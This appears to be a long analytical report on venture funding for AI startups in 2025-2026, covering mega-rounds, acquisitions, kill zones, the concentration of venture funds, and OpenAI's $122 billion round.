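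Data on how many people new AI companies employ would help test this, but funding databases mainly record money. The Chinese labs' accounts at least show how widely capital needs vary. MiniMax spent about $8 million a week in 2025, only 15 percent of it on staff. The average American startup's first financing, about $4 million, would have covered half a week of MiniMax's spending. The statistics count both kinds of company as "AI startups".

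### Do the giant rounds go where the costs are?

If computing costs cause giant rounds, then labs, chip makers and data-center companies should raise them, and software companies shouldn't. Here are the companies behind the largest AI fundraisings of 2026, sorted by type:

| Type of company | Companies | Does computing cost predict a giant round? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier or general-purpose lab | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Mistral | Yes |
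| Data centers | Crusoe | Yes |
| Driverless taxis | Waymo | Partly, since vehicles and testing cost a lot too |
| Data software | Databricks | No |

The labs also raised most of the money. In the first quarter, OpenAI raised 62 percent of the total for the five largest American fundraisers. In the second quarter, Anthropic's $65 billion round was far larger than the other American rounds of $1 billion or more. The four largest AI rounds of the third quarter totaled $23.9 billion. OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence raised 63 percent of that, Databricks 21 percent and Crusoe 16 percent.

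This supports the cost explanation fairly well, with Databricks as the clearest exception. Databricks uses a lot of computing, but its needs grow with its sales, so customers should be paying for most of it. The absence of chip makers is less of a problem, because Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has been on the stock market since 1999 and doesn't need private rounds.

The test is also rough because it covers only the very largest fundraisings. Rounds of $1 billion or $2 billion could go to a more varied group of companies, and they are small enough that an acquisition or a large sales force could use up the money.

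The cost of building AI is a much weaker explanation for larger rounds outside the leading labs. Investors closed 299 mega-rounds worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, across all sectors, but only a handful of companies compete at the frontier of computing power. Median American rounds at Series A to D also grew by a third to a half between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Labs could be raising other companies' costs by bidding up AI engineers' pay, but that would be due more to the labs' money than to the price of computing.

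The cost of building AI does not explain the larger rounds in 2021, when the number of AI mega-rounds more than doubled. In Epoch AI's data, no training run through 2021 cost more than about $4 million, and the most expensive one that year was by Microsoft and Nvidia, which are not startups. Even if experiments had cost ten times as much as the final training run, the smallest mega-round would have paid for both twice over.

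## Is the AI industry maturing or consolidating?

The average round rises slowly as AI startups mature, but this can't explain the giant rounds, because many of them now go to companies less than five years old. Acquisitions of AI startups reached a record in 2025, but the number of newly funded AI companies grew faster.

People often confuse maturity with consolidation because both predict fewer, larger rounds. As an industry matures, startups funded years ago reach the stages at which companies raise more money, and newcomers find fewer openings. In consolidation, companies buy each other or drive each other out, and investors back the survivors.

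### Larger rounds with no change in behavior

Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, gives the median round at each stage for software companies that use Carta, a service that keeps startups' share registers. Suppose 800 startups each raise the median seed round, and half the companies at each stage reach the next one two years later. The halving and the two years are invented, but the round sizes are Walker's:

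| Stage | Companies | Each raises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 800 | $4.1 million | $3.3 billion |
| Series A | 400 | $14.4 million | $5.8 billion |
| Series B | 200 | $25 million | $5.0 billion |
| Series C | 100 | $40 million | $4.0 billion |
| Series D | 50 | $63 million | $3.2 billion |

Between seed and Series C, the number of rounds falls from 800 to 100 and the average round grows almost tenfold, even though investors have not changed their behavior.

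A real industry also has newcomers. If another 800 startups begin every two years, the mean round across all stages rises from $4.1 million to $13.7 million by the eighth year and then stops growing. The number of rounds rises too, from 800 to 1,550. To get fewer newly funded companies as well, the number of newcomers has to shrink. In the next table, each new group has 80 fewer startups than the last:

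| Year | New startups | All rounds | Total money | Mean round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 | $3.3 billion | $4.1 million |
| 2 | 720 | 1,120 | $8.7 billion | $7.8 million |
| 4 | 640 | 1,200 | $12.8 billion | $10.7 million |
| 6 | 560 | 1,160 | $15.4 billion | $13.3 million |
| 8 | 480 | 1,060 | $16.8 billion | $15.8 million |

The AI Index described this pattern in 2021. The pattern can arise without a pandemic, a rise in interest rates or expensive computing.

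However, this effect is slow. If new companies enter at a steady rate, the mean round in the example grows by only 14 percent between the sixth and eighth years, while in Stanford HAI's data the mean AI round grew by 46 percent in 2025 alone. The example also assumes that round sizes at each stage stay fixed, and an older mix of companies can't explain why the median round has grown within stages.

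### How old are the companies that get the money?

If maturity were behind the largest rounds, they should go mainly to older companies. Crunchbase's figures for the third quarter of 2026, as International Business Times reported them, point the other way. Half of the $159 billion that startups raised worldwide went to companies founded since 2022. Of the eight companies that raised $3 billion or more, five were at most four years old. (These figures cover all sectors, but frontier labs and data center companies were the most common types among the eight.)

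The first of these figures can be reconciled with a maturing industry. In the example with steady entry, startups within four years of their seed round end up with two thirds of the money because there are so many of them. The ages of the eight largest fundraisers are harder to reconcile with maturity, since the biggest rounds in the example always go to the oldest companies.

The third-quarter figures also make young companies' share of funding look large, because Crunchbase recorded no new giant round for OpenAI or Anthropic. In the first quarter, OpenAI, founded in 2015, raised $122 billion and Anthropic, founded in 2021, raised $30 billion, according to the April issue of CB Insights' newsletter *AIming high* (2026). The two rounds made up 53 percent of all the venture money CB Insights recorded worldwide, so companies founded since 2022 got less than half.

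OpenAI and Anthropic fit the idea of maturing companies in that both had investors for years before their largest rounds. But OpenAI's round was about 1,900 times the median Series D in Walker's data. A company's age might explain why it is raising a late round, but it explains very little of why a round would be that large.

The AI industry has clearly matured in a different sense, that of revenue and customers. According to CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026), AI companies that became unicorns in 2025 were typically already operating at commercial scale, while most of those from 2024 were still testing or introducing their products. Some AI companies now acquire customers and revenue very quickly. The coding startup Cursor was four years old when SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion.

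AI startups also seem to move through the stages faster. According to PitchBook and NVCA, about 12 percent of US AI companies that raised their first venture money in 2025 had raised a second round by the middle of 2026, compared with 7 percent of other companies. If each stage in the example took one year instead of two, the mean round size would stop rising after four years, and a Series D company would be only about four years old. A faster life cycle could therefore explain some large rounds at young companies, but not the huge sums that some companies raise at the start.

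### Labs that begin with a giant round

Several new AI labs have skipped small rounds. Chittum reports that Mirendil, a research lab whose founders came from Google and Anthropic, raised a $1 billion Series A in November 2026. DeepSeek raised a $7.5 billion Series A in the second quarter, according to the July issue of CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026). Project Prometheus, which works on AI for the physical world and is backed by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, raised $12 billion in its Series B.

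This began before 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI each raised a $2 billion round in 2025, and PitchBook calculates that the three took 18 percent of the money in its index of emerging-technology deals.

A few such rounds can outweigh the effect of the life cycle. One $1 billion first round in the last year of the steady example would raise the mean from $13.7 million to $14.3 million. It would also make the market younger by any measure that weights companies by the money they raise.

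Prices at the top of the seed market have risen in the same way. Walker reports that a seed-stage company at the 95th percentile was worth $72.2 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $200.4 million a year later, an increase of 178 percent. During the boom of 2020 and 2021, the yearly increase was 92 percent.

Founders without a famous employer on their résumés have found it harder to raise money. Roseanne Wincek of Renegade Partners told Chittum that a startup probably needs $1 million of annual recurring revenue to raise "a decent seed", which used to be enough for a Series A. Wincek said "ultra-pedigree founders" are the exception and can raise very large rounds with only a slide deck.

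That higher bar would fit a maturing industry with fewer openings, and Walker does see fewer early rounds among Carta's customers. But first financings across the United States have risen since 2024, and so has the number of newly funded AI companies. It may have become harder to start with a lot of funding, even as small first checks became more common.

Large first rounds aren't obviously safer investments, either. In PitchBook's *The State of Consumer AI* (2026), 16.1 percent of consumer AI companies failed after a seed round, but they had received 34.8 percent of the seed money. The median failed company had raised $3.9 million and the median successful one $3.7 million, so most of the gap between those percentages comes from the largest quarter of seed rounds. Consumer apps are a poor guide to research labs, but these figures don't support the idea that investors make large first investments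 only in companies that have already proved themselves.

### How many AI startups do other companies buy?

Acquisitions are the most direct evidence of consolidation, and they have become much more common. Crowdfund Insider's *Tech Exits in H1 2025* (2025), using CB Insights' data, reports a record 177 AI acquisitions worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, almost double the quarterly average of 89 since 2020. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Sector Remains Steady with Consistent VC Inflows, Shifting Deal Dynamics* (2026) reports 782 in all of 2025, 1.5 times as many as in 2024.

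The count may have risen sharply in 2026. CB Insights recorded 447 AI exits in the second quarter, although it includes stock-market listings and could be using a broader definition of AI. Acquisitions across all sectors fell 10 percent in the same quarter.

These counts vary widely by source, because most of the acquired companies are small and most prices are undisclosed. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz counts 5,700 AI and machine-learning acquisitions from 2020 to 2025, more than twice as many as CB Insights' averages imply. Only 21 percent had a disclosed price, and in most of the others a larger company absorbed a small team.

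AI startups are also buying each other. Dina reports from Crunchbase's data that they made 195 such acquisitions between January and early October 2026, more than in all of 2025. Some buyers pay with money or shares that giant rounds made possible, so large rounds are sometimes a cause of consolidation as well as a result of it. The chief financial officer of Legora, which makes AI tools for lawyers, told Dina that the company explicitly plans to use acquisitions to build its product faster.

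A record number of acquisitions doesn't mean that the industry is shrinking, though. By Stanford HAI's count, there were more than four newly funded AI companies for every acquisition in 2025, and their number rose 71 percent that year, while acquisitions rose about 50 percent. Relative to the number of newcomers, AI startups were selling themselves slightly less often than before. (The two counts come from different databases, and some acquired companies never raised venture money.)

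Successful startups also usually sell to a larger company instead of listing on the stock market. Listings made up half of startup exits in the 1990s but only about a tenth more recently, according to research by Mark Lemley and Andrew McCreary summarized in Network Law Review. A healthy startup market therefore produces many acquisitions.

The ages of acquired companies better show how acquisitions affect funding. CB Insights found that the AI companies big technology firms bought in the first quarter of 2026 were 4.5 years old on average, compared with 7.6 years for all AI acquisitions. Young companies also account for the wider increase in acquisitions. *Early Stage Startup Acquisitions Jumped 30 Percent in H1 2025* (Walker, 2025) reports that acquisitions of Carta's customers rose about 18 percent in a year, entirely because acquisitions of early-stage companies rose more than 30 percent.

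A startup that sells itself after a seed round or Series A never raises a Series B. Early acquisitions can therefore reduce the number of later rounds even if just as many companies get a first financing. They could also help explain why US Series A counts have stayed flat since 2023 while first financings have risen, but the acquisition data don't show how many of the acquired companies would otherwise have raised a Series A.

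Consolidation among the largest companies can even make the private investment figures look less concentrated. SpaceX merged with xAI in early 2026 and has since listed on the stock market, so any money it now raises for xAI's computing won't appear as a private round.

Pressure to sell may be stronger outside AI. The Italian software company Bending Spoons plans to buy Airtable, which makes software for organizing data, for $1.3 billion. Law360's *$1.3B Airtable Deal Highlights Software M&A Revival* places the deal in a wave of software mergers that followed a sharp fall in private valuations, and lists AI as a further source of pressure. This is consistent with the funding data, which show that US deals outside AI have dropped since 2021 while AI deals have not.

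### Hiring the founders and licensing the technology

Acquisition counts miss some deals that have much the same effect. In a hiring-and-licensing deal, a large company hires a startup's leaders and pays to license its technology, but the startup continues to exist. Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* names the coding startup Windsurf and the chatbot company Character.AI as examples. The law firm says companies often choose unusual deal structures because valuations are high, regulation limits ordinary purchases, and AI businesses are hard to value.

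These deals can be very large. Tunguz puts Google's deal with Character.AI at $2.5 billion and Microsoft's with Inflection AI at $650 million. Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from the chip company Groq, a deal CB Insights calls a "quasi-acquisition".

In these deals, nobody buys the startup and it sells no new shares, so a strict database would record neither an acquisition nor a funding round. Yet the startup may stop competing, and its investors may get their money back. Counting these deals would strengthen the evidence for consolidation among AI developers, where the cost of staying at the frontier already favors a few companies.

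### Meta and Scale AI

Meta's June 2025 deal with Scale AI creates the opposite problem, because venture databases record it as a funding round although it resembles a purchase. Scale prepares and labels data for training AI models, and its customers included Google and OpenAI, two rivals Meta wanted to catch up with.

Fortune (2025) reported that Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Other reports give a slightly higher price. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), the shares had no voting rights, so Meta did not gain formal control.

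Meta hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its new AI lab, though he kept a seat on Scale's board. Few of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow him. Scale named its chief strategy officer, Jason Droege, interim chief executive and agreed to do more business with Meta.

Scale planned to pay part of the $14.3 billion to its shareholders, who would keep their shares, Verdict reported. Existing investors would thus receive cash, much as they do when a company is sold, and Scale would have less to spend on its business.

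Sources classify the deal differently. Tunguz lists Scale as "sold", and CB Insights classes the deal, like Nvidia's Groq license, as a quasi-acquisition. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* compares it with the Inflection and Character.AI deals and with Amazon's deal with Adept AI. In its *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Meta called it a "minority investment", part of the $15.1 billion it put into private companies' shares that quarter.

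What followed looks more like the aftermath of a purchase than of a successful round. Scale, a supplier to the whole industry, had become closely tied to one of its customers. It laid off staff in July, and there were reports of large partners pulling back, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). Scale then expanded beyond data labeling into AI applications and services, with a focus on government customers.

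How the deal is labeled visibly affects the statistics. PitchBook and NVCA put US venture investment in 2025 at $319.2 billion. If that total includes the whole $14.3 billion, reclassifying the deal as an acquisition would lower the total by 4.5 percent and the mega-round share from 67 to 65 percent. Investment would still be concentrated in mega-rounds, but this is a large change for one deal among more than 15,000.

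### Do startups near a dominant company lose funding?

Dominant companies might also reduce the number of startups without buying many of them. Venture investors use the term "kill zone" for products so close to a dominant company's business that startups making them aren't worth funding.

Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020) argue in *Kill Zone* that the chance of selling to a large company at a good price may not encourage new startups on digital platforms such as social networks, where switching takes effort and most people want to be where others already are. Otherwise, one would expect that chance to give founders and investors more reason to create a startup.

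The argument depends on early users, who try a new platform first and attract everyone else. If these users expect the dominant company to buy the startup, they have little reason to switch, because the startup's better features will soon be added to the platform they already use. The startup then attracts fewer users and has less bargaining power when it negotiates its sale.

Suppose a startup costs $90 million to build, and its technology is worth $120 million to the dominant company. If that company buys the startup, the two split the gain from the merger equally.

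| | Early users switch | Early users wait |
|---|---|---|
| Startup's value if it stays independent | $100 million | $40 million |
| Gain from merging | $20 million | $80 million |
| Sale price | $110 million | $80 million |
| Investors' profit after the $90 million cost | $20 million | −$10 million |

In the first column, the chance of a sale makes the startup more attractive, as the standard argument predicts. In the second, nobody funds the startup, although it would have been worth $100 million if the law had banned a merger and users had switched.

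Kamepalli and colleagues studied the nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018. Using PitchBook data, they measured early-stage investment in similar startups for three years before and after each purchase, relative to investment in all software startups. After the purchase, investment in the similar startups fell by more than 40 percent, the number of deals fell by more than 20 percent, and first rounds also fell. After 178 large software acquisitions by other companies, investment in similar startups rose by more than 40 percent and the number of deals stayed roughly flat.

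The evidence covers only nine purchases, and Kamepalli and colleagues call it suggestive. The number of deals was already falling before the purchases. Google and Facebook may also have bought companies in fields whose popularity had peaked, where investment would have fallen anyway. The comparison with other acquisitions is less clear because a regression in the same paper finds that investment fell after those too, though by less.

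Other research is divided. The economist Ian Hathaway found that first financings had fallen much more in the main fields of Amazon, Google and Facebook than in comparable industries, according to Technology Liberation Front (2018). Phillips and Zhdanov (2013), however, found that an active acquisition market encourages small firms to innovate. Prado and Bauer (2022), in *Big Tech Platform Acquisitions of Start-Ups and Venture Capital Funding for Innovation*, found that venture funding in a field rose after the largest technology companies bought startups there, but the increase faded within months.

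A dominant company can also deter startups by copying them. *The Kill Zone*, by Motta and Shelegia, describes how Facebook bought Onavo, a company that tracked what people did online, which let Facebook spot fast-growing apps early and then imitate or buy them. Wen and Zhu (2019) found that Android developers facing a growing threat of Google entering their market innovated less and raised prices on the threatened apps, but moved some of their effort to other apps. A kill zone may therefore change what startups build more than how many startups there are.

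Even if the original results are right, the kill zone could explain a fall in the number of funded AI companies but not the larger rounds. In those results, investment fell by 40 percent and the number of deals by 20 percent, so the average round near the dominant companies shrank by about a quarter.

It is also unclear how well the argument applies to frontier labs. A lab that sells its model to startups can see which of them are growing fastest, so there is a real danger that it will copy them. But switching between models is fairly easy. OpenRouter, for example, gives developers access to many labs' models through one service. *US trio lead on multibillion-dollar Stripe-OpenRouter deal* (Peacock, 2026) reported that the payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion. Kamepalli and colleagues conclude that entrants do better when platforms work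 together.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding tools, so coding is an obvious place to look for a kill zone in AI. Yet Cursor received its $60 billion offer, and Cognition, another coding startup, raised $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These deals don't rule out a kill zone, because funding databases don't record the startups that investors turned down. A better test would compare first financings in a field before and after a lab releases a competing product, using other AI fields as a control.

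## Do fewer, larger venture funds mean fewer companies get money?

In the United States, the shift to fewer, larger venture funds has not so far meant that fewer companies get money. The number of venture funds that finished raising money halved between 2022 and 2025, yet about as many companies raised a first round in 2025 as in 2022. Funds invest over several years, though, so part of the effect may still come. Larger funds have probably helped make ordinary rounds larger, but they don't have enough money to account for the giant ones.

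### How a fund's size affects its checks

Partners in a venture firm sit on boards and advise founders, so each can follow only so many companies. A fund 50 times as large therefore doesn't back 50 times as many. Here are two invented funds that each charge 2 percent of the committed money a year for ten years:

| | $100 million fund | $5 billion fund |
|---|---|---|
| Companies backed | 25 | 50 |
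| Average per company | $4 million | $100 million |
| Average after fees | $3.2 million | $80 million |
| Yearly fee | $2 million | $100 million |
| Company value needed to triple the fund | $1.5 billion | $75 billion |

(The last row adds up the value of all the companies at exit and assumes that the fund owns 20 percent of each.)

The larger fund has to invest 25 times as much in each company. To keep its average investment at $4 million, it would need to back 1,250 companies. The investors whom Gompers and colleagues surveyed spent 118 hours examining each company they backed. At that rate, 1,250 companies would take 147,500 hours, or a year's work for about 74 people, not including time spent serving on boards.

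But a fund with a yearly fee of $100 million could afford 74 more people, so limited attention can't be the whole explanation. Firms can also spend less attention on each company. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that investors did this after cloud computing made startups cheaper to test. (The fee is also a reason to raise a large fund in the first place, because the firm collects it even if the investments do badly.)

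The possible profit probably matters more. PitchBook gives the example of a $10 million investment that grows 50-fold to $500 million. That would be about 3 percent of what Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms, raised in the first half of 2026. A $2 million investment that did equally well would pay back an entire $100 million fund.

A large fund can invest a high average amount per company and still make many small first investments. PitchBook describes seed deals as partly a way for the largest firms to find companies for later, bigger investments. If a $5 billion fund puts $5 million into each of 40 seed companies, it uses only 4 percent of its money and gets an early look at 40 companies that might later receive $100 million.

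### Most of the new money goes to a few firms

US venture funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to NVCA, funds of $500 million or more raised 78.1 percent of it, although they made up only 6.0 percent of the funds that finished raising money. Firms on their fourth fund or later raised 88.2 percent. Only 81 first-time funds finished raising money, and they raised about 4.5 percent of the total, an average of roughly $60 million each.

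PitchBook and NVCA report that five firms took 73.1 percent of new commitments in the first quarter, and the next ten took 15.4 percent. A single quarter can exaggerate concentration, because a large firm raises money only every few years. Over the first half of the year, the three largest fundraisers, Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital, took 48.1 percent.

In the first half of 2026, the median US venture fund had $10.8 million, far below the mean of $188.1 million.

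Venture funds under $1 billion raised about $58 billion in 2024 and $47 billion in 2025. Their pace barely changed in the first half of 2026, when they raised about $23 billion. Their share of the money raised fell in 2026 because funds of $1 billion or more raised $49.5 billion in six months, compared with $27.5 billion in all of 2025.

Some small funds may still be doing much worse than this total suggests. Team8, itself an investor, found that institutional money for small venture funds was at its lowest since the dot-com era (Riley, 2026, *Team8 finds institutional money for small venture funds at a post-dot-com low*).

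Late reporting affects counts of funds as well as counts of rounds. TrueBridge's *State of the Venture Capital Industry* cites an early PitchBook count of 537 US funds and $66.1 billion for 2025. By June 2026, the count for that year had risen to 907 funds and $74.9 billion. The 370 additional funds added only $8.8 billion, or about $24 million each on average, so the early count had mostly missed small funds.

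This makes it doubtful that the number of funds is still falling. The first half of 2026 had 405 funds, which is less than half of the 907 for all of 2025 but about 50 percent more than half of the early count for 2025. PitchBook may also have widened its coverage in the meantime, so the number of funds could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The number of first-time funds fell from 479 in 2022 to 146 in 2025, a decline much too large for reporting lag to explain.

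Fewer investors also seem to be active worldwide. CB Insights counted 9,999 active investors in the first quarter of 2026, 10 percent fewer than in the previous quarter and the fewest since the third quarter of 2020. This was also a first count, and CB Insights later raised its deal count for the same quarter by about 30 percent. Some of the added deals probably involved investors it had not yet counted as active.

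### Why limited partners keep to firms they know

PitchBook and NVCA attribute the concentration to a shortage of exits. Limited partners have received little cash from their existing funds, so they reserve new commitments for the managers they trust most.

Stock-market listings of American venture-backed companies fell from 201 in 2021 to 43 in 2022, and there were no more than 50 in any of the next three years. Exits of all kinds have held up better. PitchBook and NVCA estimate that there were 1,578 in 2025, more than in 2020, although their total value was lower, at $284.1 billion compared with $338.7 billion in 2020.

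That would have been a good result for venture funds in 2020, but their holdings are now worth far more. Kyle Stanford points out that the holdings nearly doubled in value in 2021. Investors have had trouble turning that value into cash.

The distribution yield accounts for this by dividing the cash that funds pay out over a year by the value of what they hold. PitchBook puts the yield's long-run average at 17.9 percent and its low, in 2023, at 7.4 percent. The yield has since risen well above that low.

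Suppose a pension fund has $1 billion in venture funds, and during the year those funds call $100 million that it committed earlier. At the average yield, the pension fund receives $179 million and has $79 million left over. At the 2023 yield, it receives $74 million and has to find $26 million elsewhere to meet those commitments.

If an investor in venture funds normally commits to ten funds a year and can now afford only four, it will probably choose four managers it already backs. If it turns down a successful firm, it may lose its place in that firm's next fund, and a new manager has no record to judge. A moderate shortage of cash can therefore leave first-time managers with no funding.

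Limited partners as a group paid more into US venture funds than they got back for four years in a row. PitchBook estimated that the gap since 2022 had reached roughly $169 billion at the end of 2025. The median North American fund started in the past decade has returned less cash than its investors paid in, though the youngest of these funds have had little time to sell anything. This median combines large and small funds, so it doesn't show whether limited partners are right to prefer the large firms.

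Exits affect fundraising after a delay. In PitchBook's data, fundraising rises and falls about a year after the distribution yield does, and new funds then make their first investments over several years. The collapse in listings in 2022 would therefore have reduced fundraising from about 2023. Seed rounds could lack the money that the unraised funds would have invested until 2027 or 2028.

Venture fundraising is also slow to recover. Exit value reached a record in the first half of 2026, but nearly 90 percent of it came from SpaceX's listing and its purchase of xAI. Many limited partners had no stake in either company, and those that did must wait longer for cash because lockups stop existing shareholders from selling for a time after a listing.

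Other evidence supports the shortage of cash as a cause. *Venture Capital Seen Heating Up Globally In 2026, Driven By AI* (Cheesley, 2026) reports that Preqin, another data provider, also found weak fundraising and growing pressure on managers to return money. The concentration of money in large funds also extends beyond venture capital. *Private capital fundraising nears fifth straight annual decline* (Didymus, 2026) reports that funds of at least $1 billion now take almost four-fifths of the money across all private capital, which includes buyouts and lending. Enthusiasm for AI startups can't be the main reason for this wider concentration.

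The largest venture funds raised much more in 2026 than in 2025, which a shortage of cash does not explain. PitchBook gives two other reasons for the increase. Sovereign wealth funds now consider venture capital large enough to absorb the sums they want to invest, and AI companies need more money than older funds could provide.

Large venture funds lead to large rounds, but large rounds also lead to large funds, because a firm needs a very large fund to keep its stake in a company that raises so much. An investor that owned 5 percent of Anthropic, for example, had to put $3.25 billion into the company's $65 billion round to avoid dilution.

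### Fewer new funds, but not fewer first financings

If a fall in the number of funds leads directly to a fall in the number of companies, first financings should have dropped sharply after 2022. The fund counts below come from PitchBook and NVCA, and the first financings from PitchBook's midyear outlook, which differs slightly from earlier editions:

| Year | Funds closed | First-time funds | Funds closed in the last four years | First financings |
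|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 952 | 269 | 3,238 | 3,982 |
| 2021 | 1,611 | 460 | 4,158 | 5,668 |
| 2022 | 1,817 | 479 | 5,179 | 5,315 |
| 2023 | 1,444 | 413 | 5,824 | 4,689 |
| 2024 | 1,218 | 285 | 6,090 | 4,604 |
| 2025 | 907 | 146 | 5,386 | 5,387 |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of new funds fell by 50 percent and the number of first-time funds by 70 percent, while first financings rose by 1 percent. In 2025 alone, the number of new funds fell by 26 percent and first financings rose by 17 percent. PitchBook noted the same contrast in December 2025.

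The fourth column shows one possible reason. A fund that closed in 2022, when the fundraising boom ended, may still have been making first investments in 2025. If funds make first investments for about four years, the number of funds able to back new companies kept growing until 2024, and in 2025 it was only 12 percent below its peak.

That support is shrinking. If 2026 ends with 810 new funds, twice the number for the first half, the four-year total will drop to about 4,380, 28 percent below the peak. So 2025 was a fairly easy test of whether fewer funds mean fewer funded companies, and the next few years will be a harder one. Early evidence for 2026 still suggests that more companies are getting funded. In its midyear outlook, PitchBook forecast more than 7,000 first financings, which would still be a record, though well below the 10,000 that PitchBook and NVCA forecast soon afterwards.

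The table also suggests that the number of funds is a poor predictor of first financings, even allowing for the delay. First financings fell in 2023 and 2024, when more funds than ever should have had money to invest. Investors evidently chose to wait, then became more willing to invest in 2025.

It is unclear how much money small funds have left. PitchBook wrote in December 2025 that many small funds from 2021 and 2022 had probably used most of their capital. A few months later, PitchBook and NVCA attributed the rise in early-stage deals partly to pressure on firms to invest money they had been holding for a while. Both could be true if some funds spent quickly in the boom and others held back.

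Stanford's figures show a gradual shift toward larger funds. Funds under $250 million held 33 percent of US dry powder (money raised but not yet invested) in 2020 and still held 25.8 percent by March 2025, while funds of $500 million or more held over half.

In Asia, the number of funds that raised money fell from 829 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, according to PitchBook figures that GamesBeat reprinted, though late reports will probably raise the 2025 count. The number of deals has been much steadier. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* reports roughly 3,000 to 3,500 deals a quarter in the region since 2023, adjusted for late reports. These deals include follow-on rounds, so this comparison is weaker evidence about new companies than the American one.

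### Who makes the first investments?

Large firms may have replaced some of the missing small funds. Stanford found that five of the 20 most active seed investors in the United States have multibillion-dollar funds, and it argues that these firms have largely made up for the apparent scarcity of early-stage money.

Andreessen Horowitz made more than 300 seed and Series A investments between the start of 2024 and early November 2025. Between January 1 and June 11, 2026, it made 74 seed, Series A and Series B investments. Three other large firms, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Sequoia, made a combined 104 in the same period.

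Though large for four firms, these numbers are small relative to the whole market. PitchBook counts 874 pre-seed, seed and early-stage deals in 2025 that involved any of the top 15 venture firms. Even if every one had been an American company's first financing, they would make up only 16 percent of the US total. Many were later rounds, since PitchBook's early stage includes Series A and B.

The 874 deals were fewer than in earlier years but raised a record $33.1 billion, or about $38 million per deal, including money from other investors. The largest firms may well have replaced the money that small funds used to provide, as Stanford argues, but they can't have replaced many of the individual investments. Smaller funds, individuals and other investors must still make most first investments.

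CB Insights gives a rough breakdown of these other investors. In the first quarter of 2026, venture firms accounted for 32 percent of deals worldwide, angels (individuals investing their own money) for 10 percent, corporations investing directly for 10 percent, and incubators and accelerators for 6 percent. These figures cover every stage, so angels and accelerators probably account for a larger share of first investments. Their share of all deals hasn't obviously grown as venture funds have become fewer. The angels' share has stayed at 9 or 10 percent since 2022, and the accelerators' share has, if anything, fallen.

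The American figures from PitchBook and NVCA leave out investments that a startup receives as part of an accelerator program, which for some startups are the first outside money. They count only what the startup raises afterwards. Even so, they include 46 seed and early-stage investments by the accelerator Y Combinator in the first quarter of 2026, as many as by Andreessen Horowitz. Y Combinator's program presumably supported more companies than that.

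Accelerators and angels weaken the link between venture funds and the number of companies that get started, because a founder can raise a small sum without a venture fund. But they don't remove it, because a company that needs $15 million for its Series A will usually have to persuade a venture firm, and angels often get their own money from exits.

### What larger funds do change

Large firms can make seed rounds more expensive for everyone else. In the first quarter of 2026, the median American seed company was valued at $18.4 million before the investment, more than twice the 2021 figure, and raised $3.0 million. A 10 percent stake in such a company costs $2.1 million. The median fund of $10.8 million has about $8.6 million to invest after fees, enough to buy four of these stakes with nothing left for follow-on rounds.

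When prices rise, small funds have to accept smaller stakes, find cheaper companies or make fewer investments. PitchBook and NVCA point out that the largest firms can afford to pay high prices early, since otherwise they would get only a small part of a later, more expensive round. It is hard to say how much these firms have raised prices, because excitement about AI would raise them too.

Larger funds also help explain why rounds have grown at little-known companies. A firm with billions to invest gains little from a $5 million Series A and will often offer more. Half of American early-stage deals now exceed $10 million, the highest proportion in at least a decade. The timing matches only roughly, because rounds kept growing in 2025 while funds of $1 billion or more raised about half as much as in 2024. Firms may have been investing what they raised in 2022, when US venture funds took in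 a record $222.4 billion.

Having fewer, larger funds also affects where companies get funded. Early-stage investors like to meet founders in person, and Bay Area firms held 44 percent of uninvested US venture capital in early 2025, while firms outside the four largest hubs held 16.5 percent. More than half of AI companies' first financings in 2025 took place in the Bay Area. If small local funds disappear, founders elsewhere may lose their best chance of a first check even while the number of companies funded nationally rises.

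Even the largest venture funds can't afford the giant rounds. American startups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $374 billion that American venture funds raised from the start of 2023 to June 2026. Some of the difference comes from foreign funds and from growth funds, which PitchBook counts as private equity.

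## Who pays for the largest rounds, and do those rounds displace smaller ones?

Technology companies promised most of the money in OpenAI's $122 billion round of 2026, while investment firms supplied most of Anthropic's $65 billion round two months later. The technology companies probably would never have put that money into small startups. Some of the investment firms also fund small startups, but no published study seems to have measured whether the giant rounds made them fund fewer.

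### OpenAI's $122 billion round

OpenAI closed the round on March 31, 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) names 28 investors but gives an amount for only one group, individuals who invested through their banks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) has the three largest amounts:

| Investor | Amount | Share of the round |
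|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | 41% |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | 25% |
| SoftBank, a Japanese investment company | $30 billion | 25% |
| Individuals, through banks | Over $3 billion | 2% |
| The other 25 named investors | Under $9 billion | 7% |

The last row is what remains of the total. It includes Microsoft as well as the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Thrive, so venture firms supplied less than 8 percent of the money.

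OpenAI calls the $122 billion "committed capital", but $35 billion of it came with conditions. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon had to invest $15 billion on March 31. It had to buy another $35 billion of shares only if OpenAI reached certain undisclosed milestones or listed on an American stock market, and the agreement would lapse at the end of 2028. Amazon could also buy the shares earlier. The price was fixed, so Amazon stood to gain if OpenAI's value rose before it bought them.

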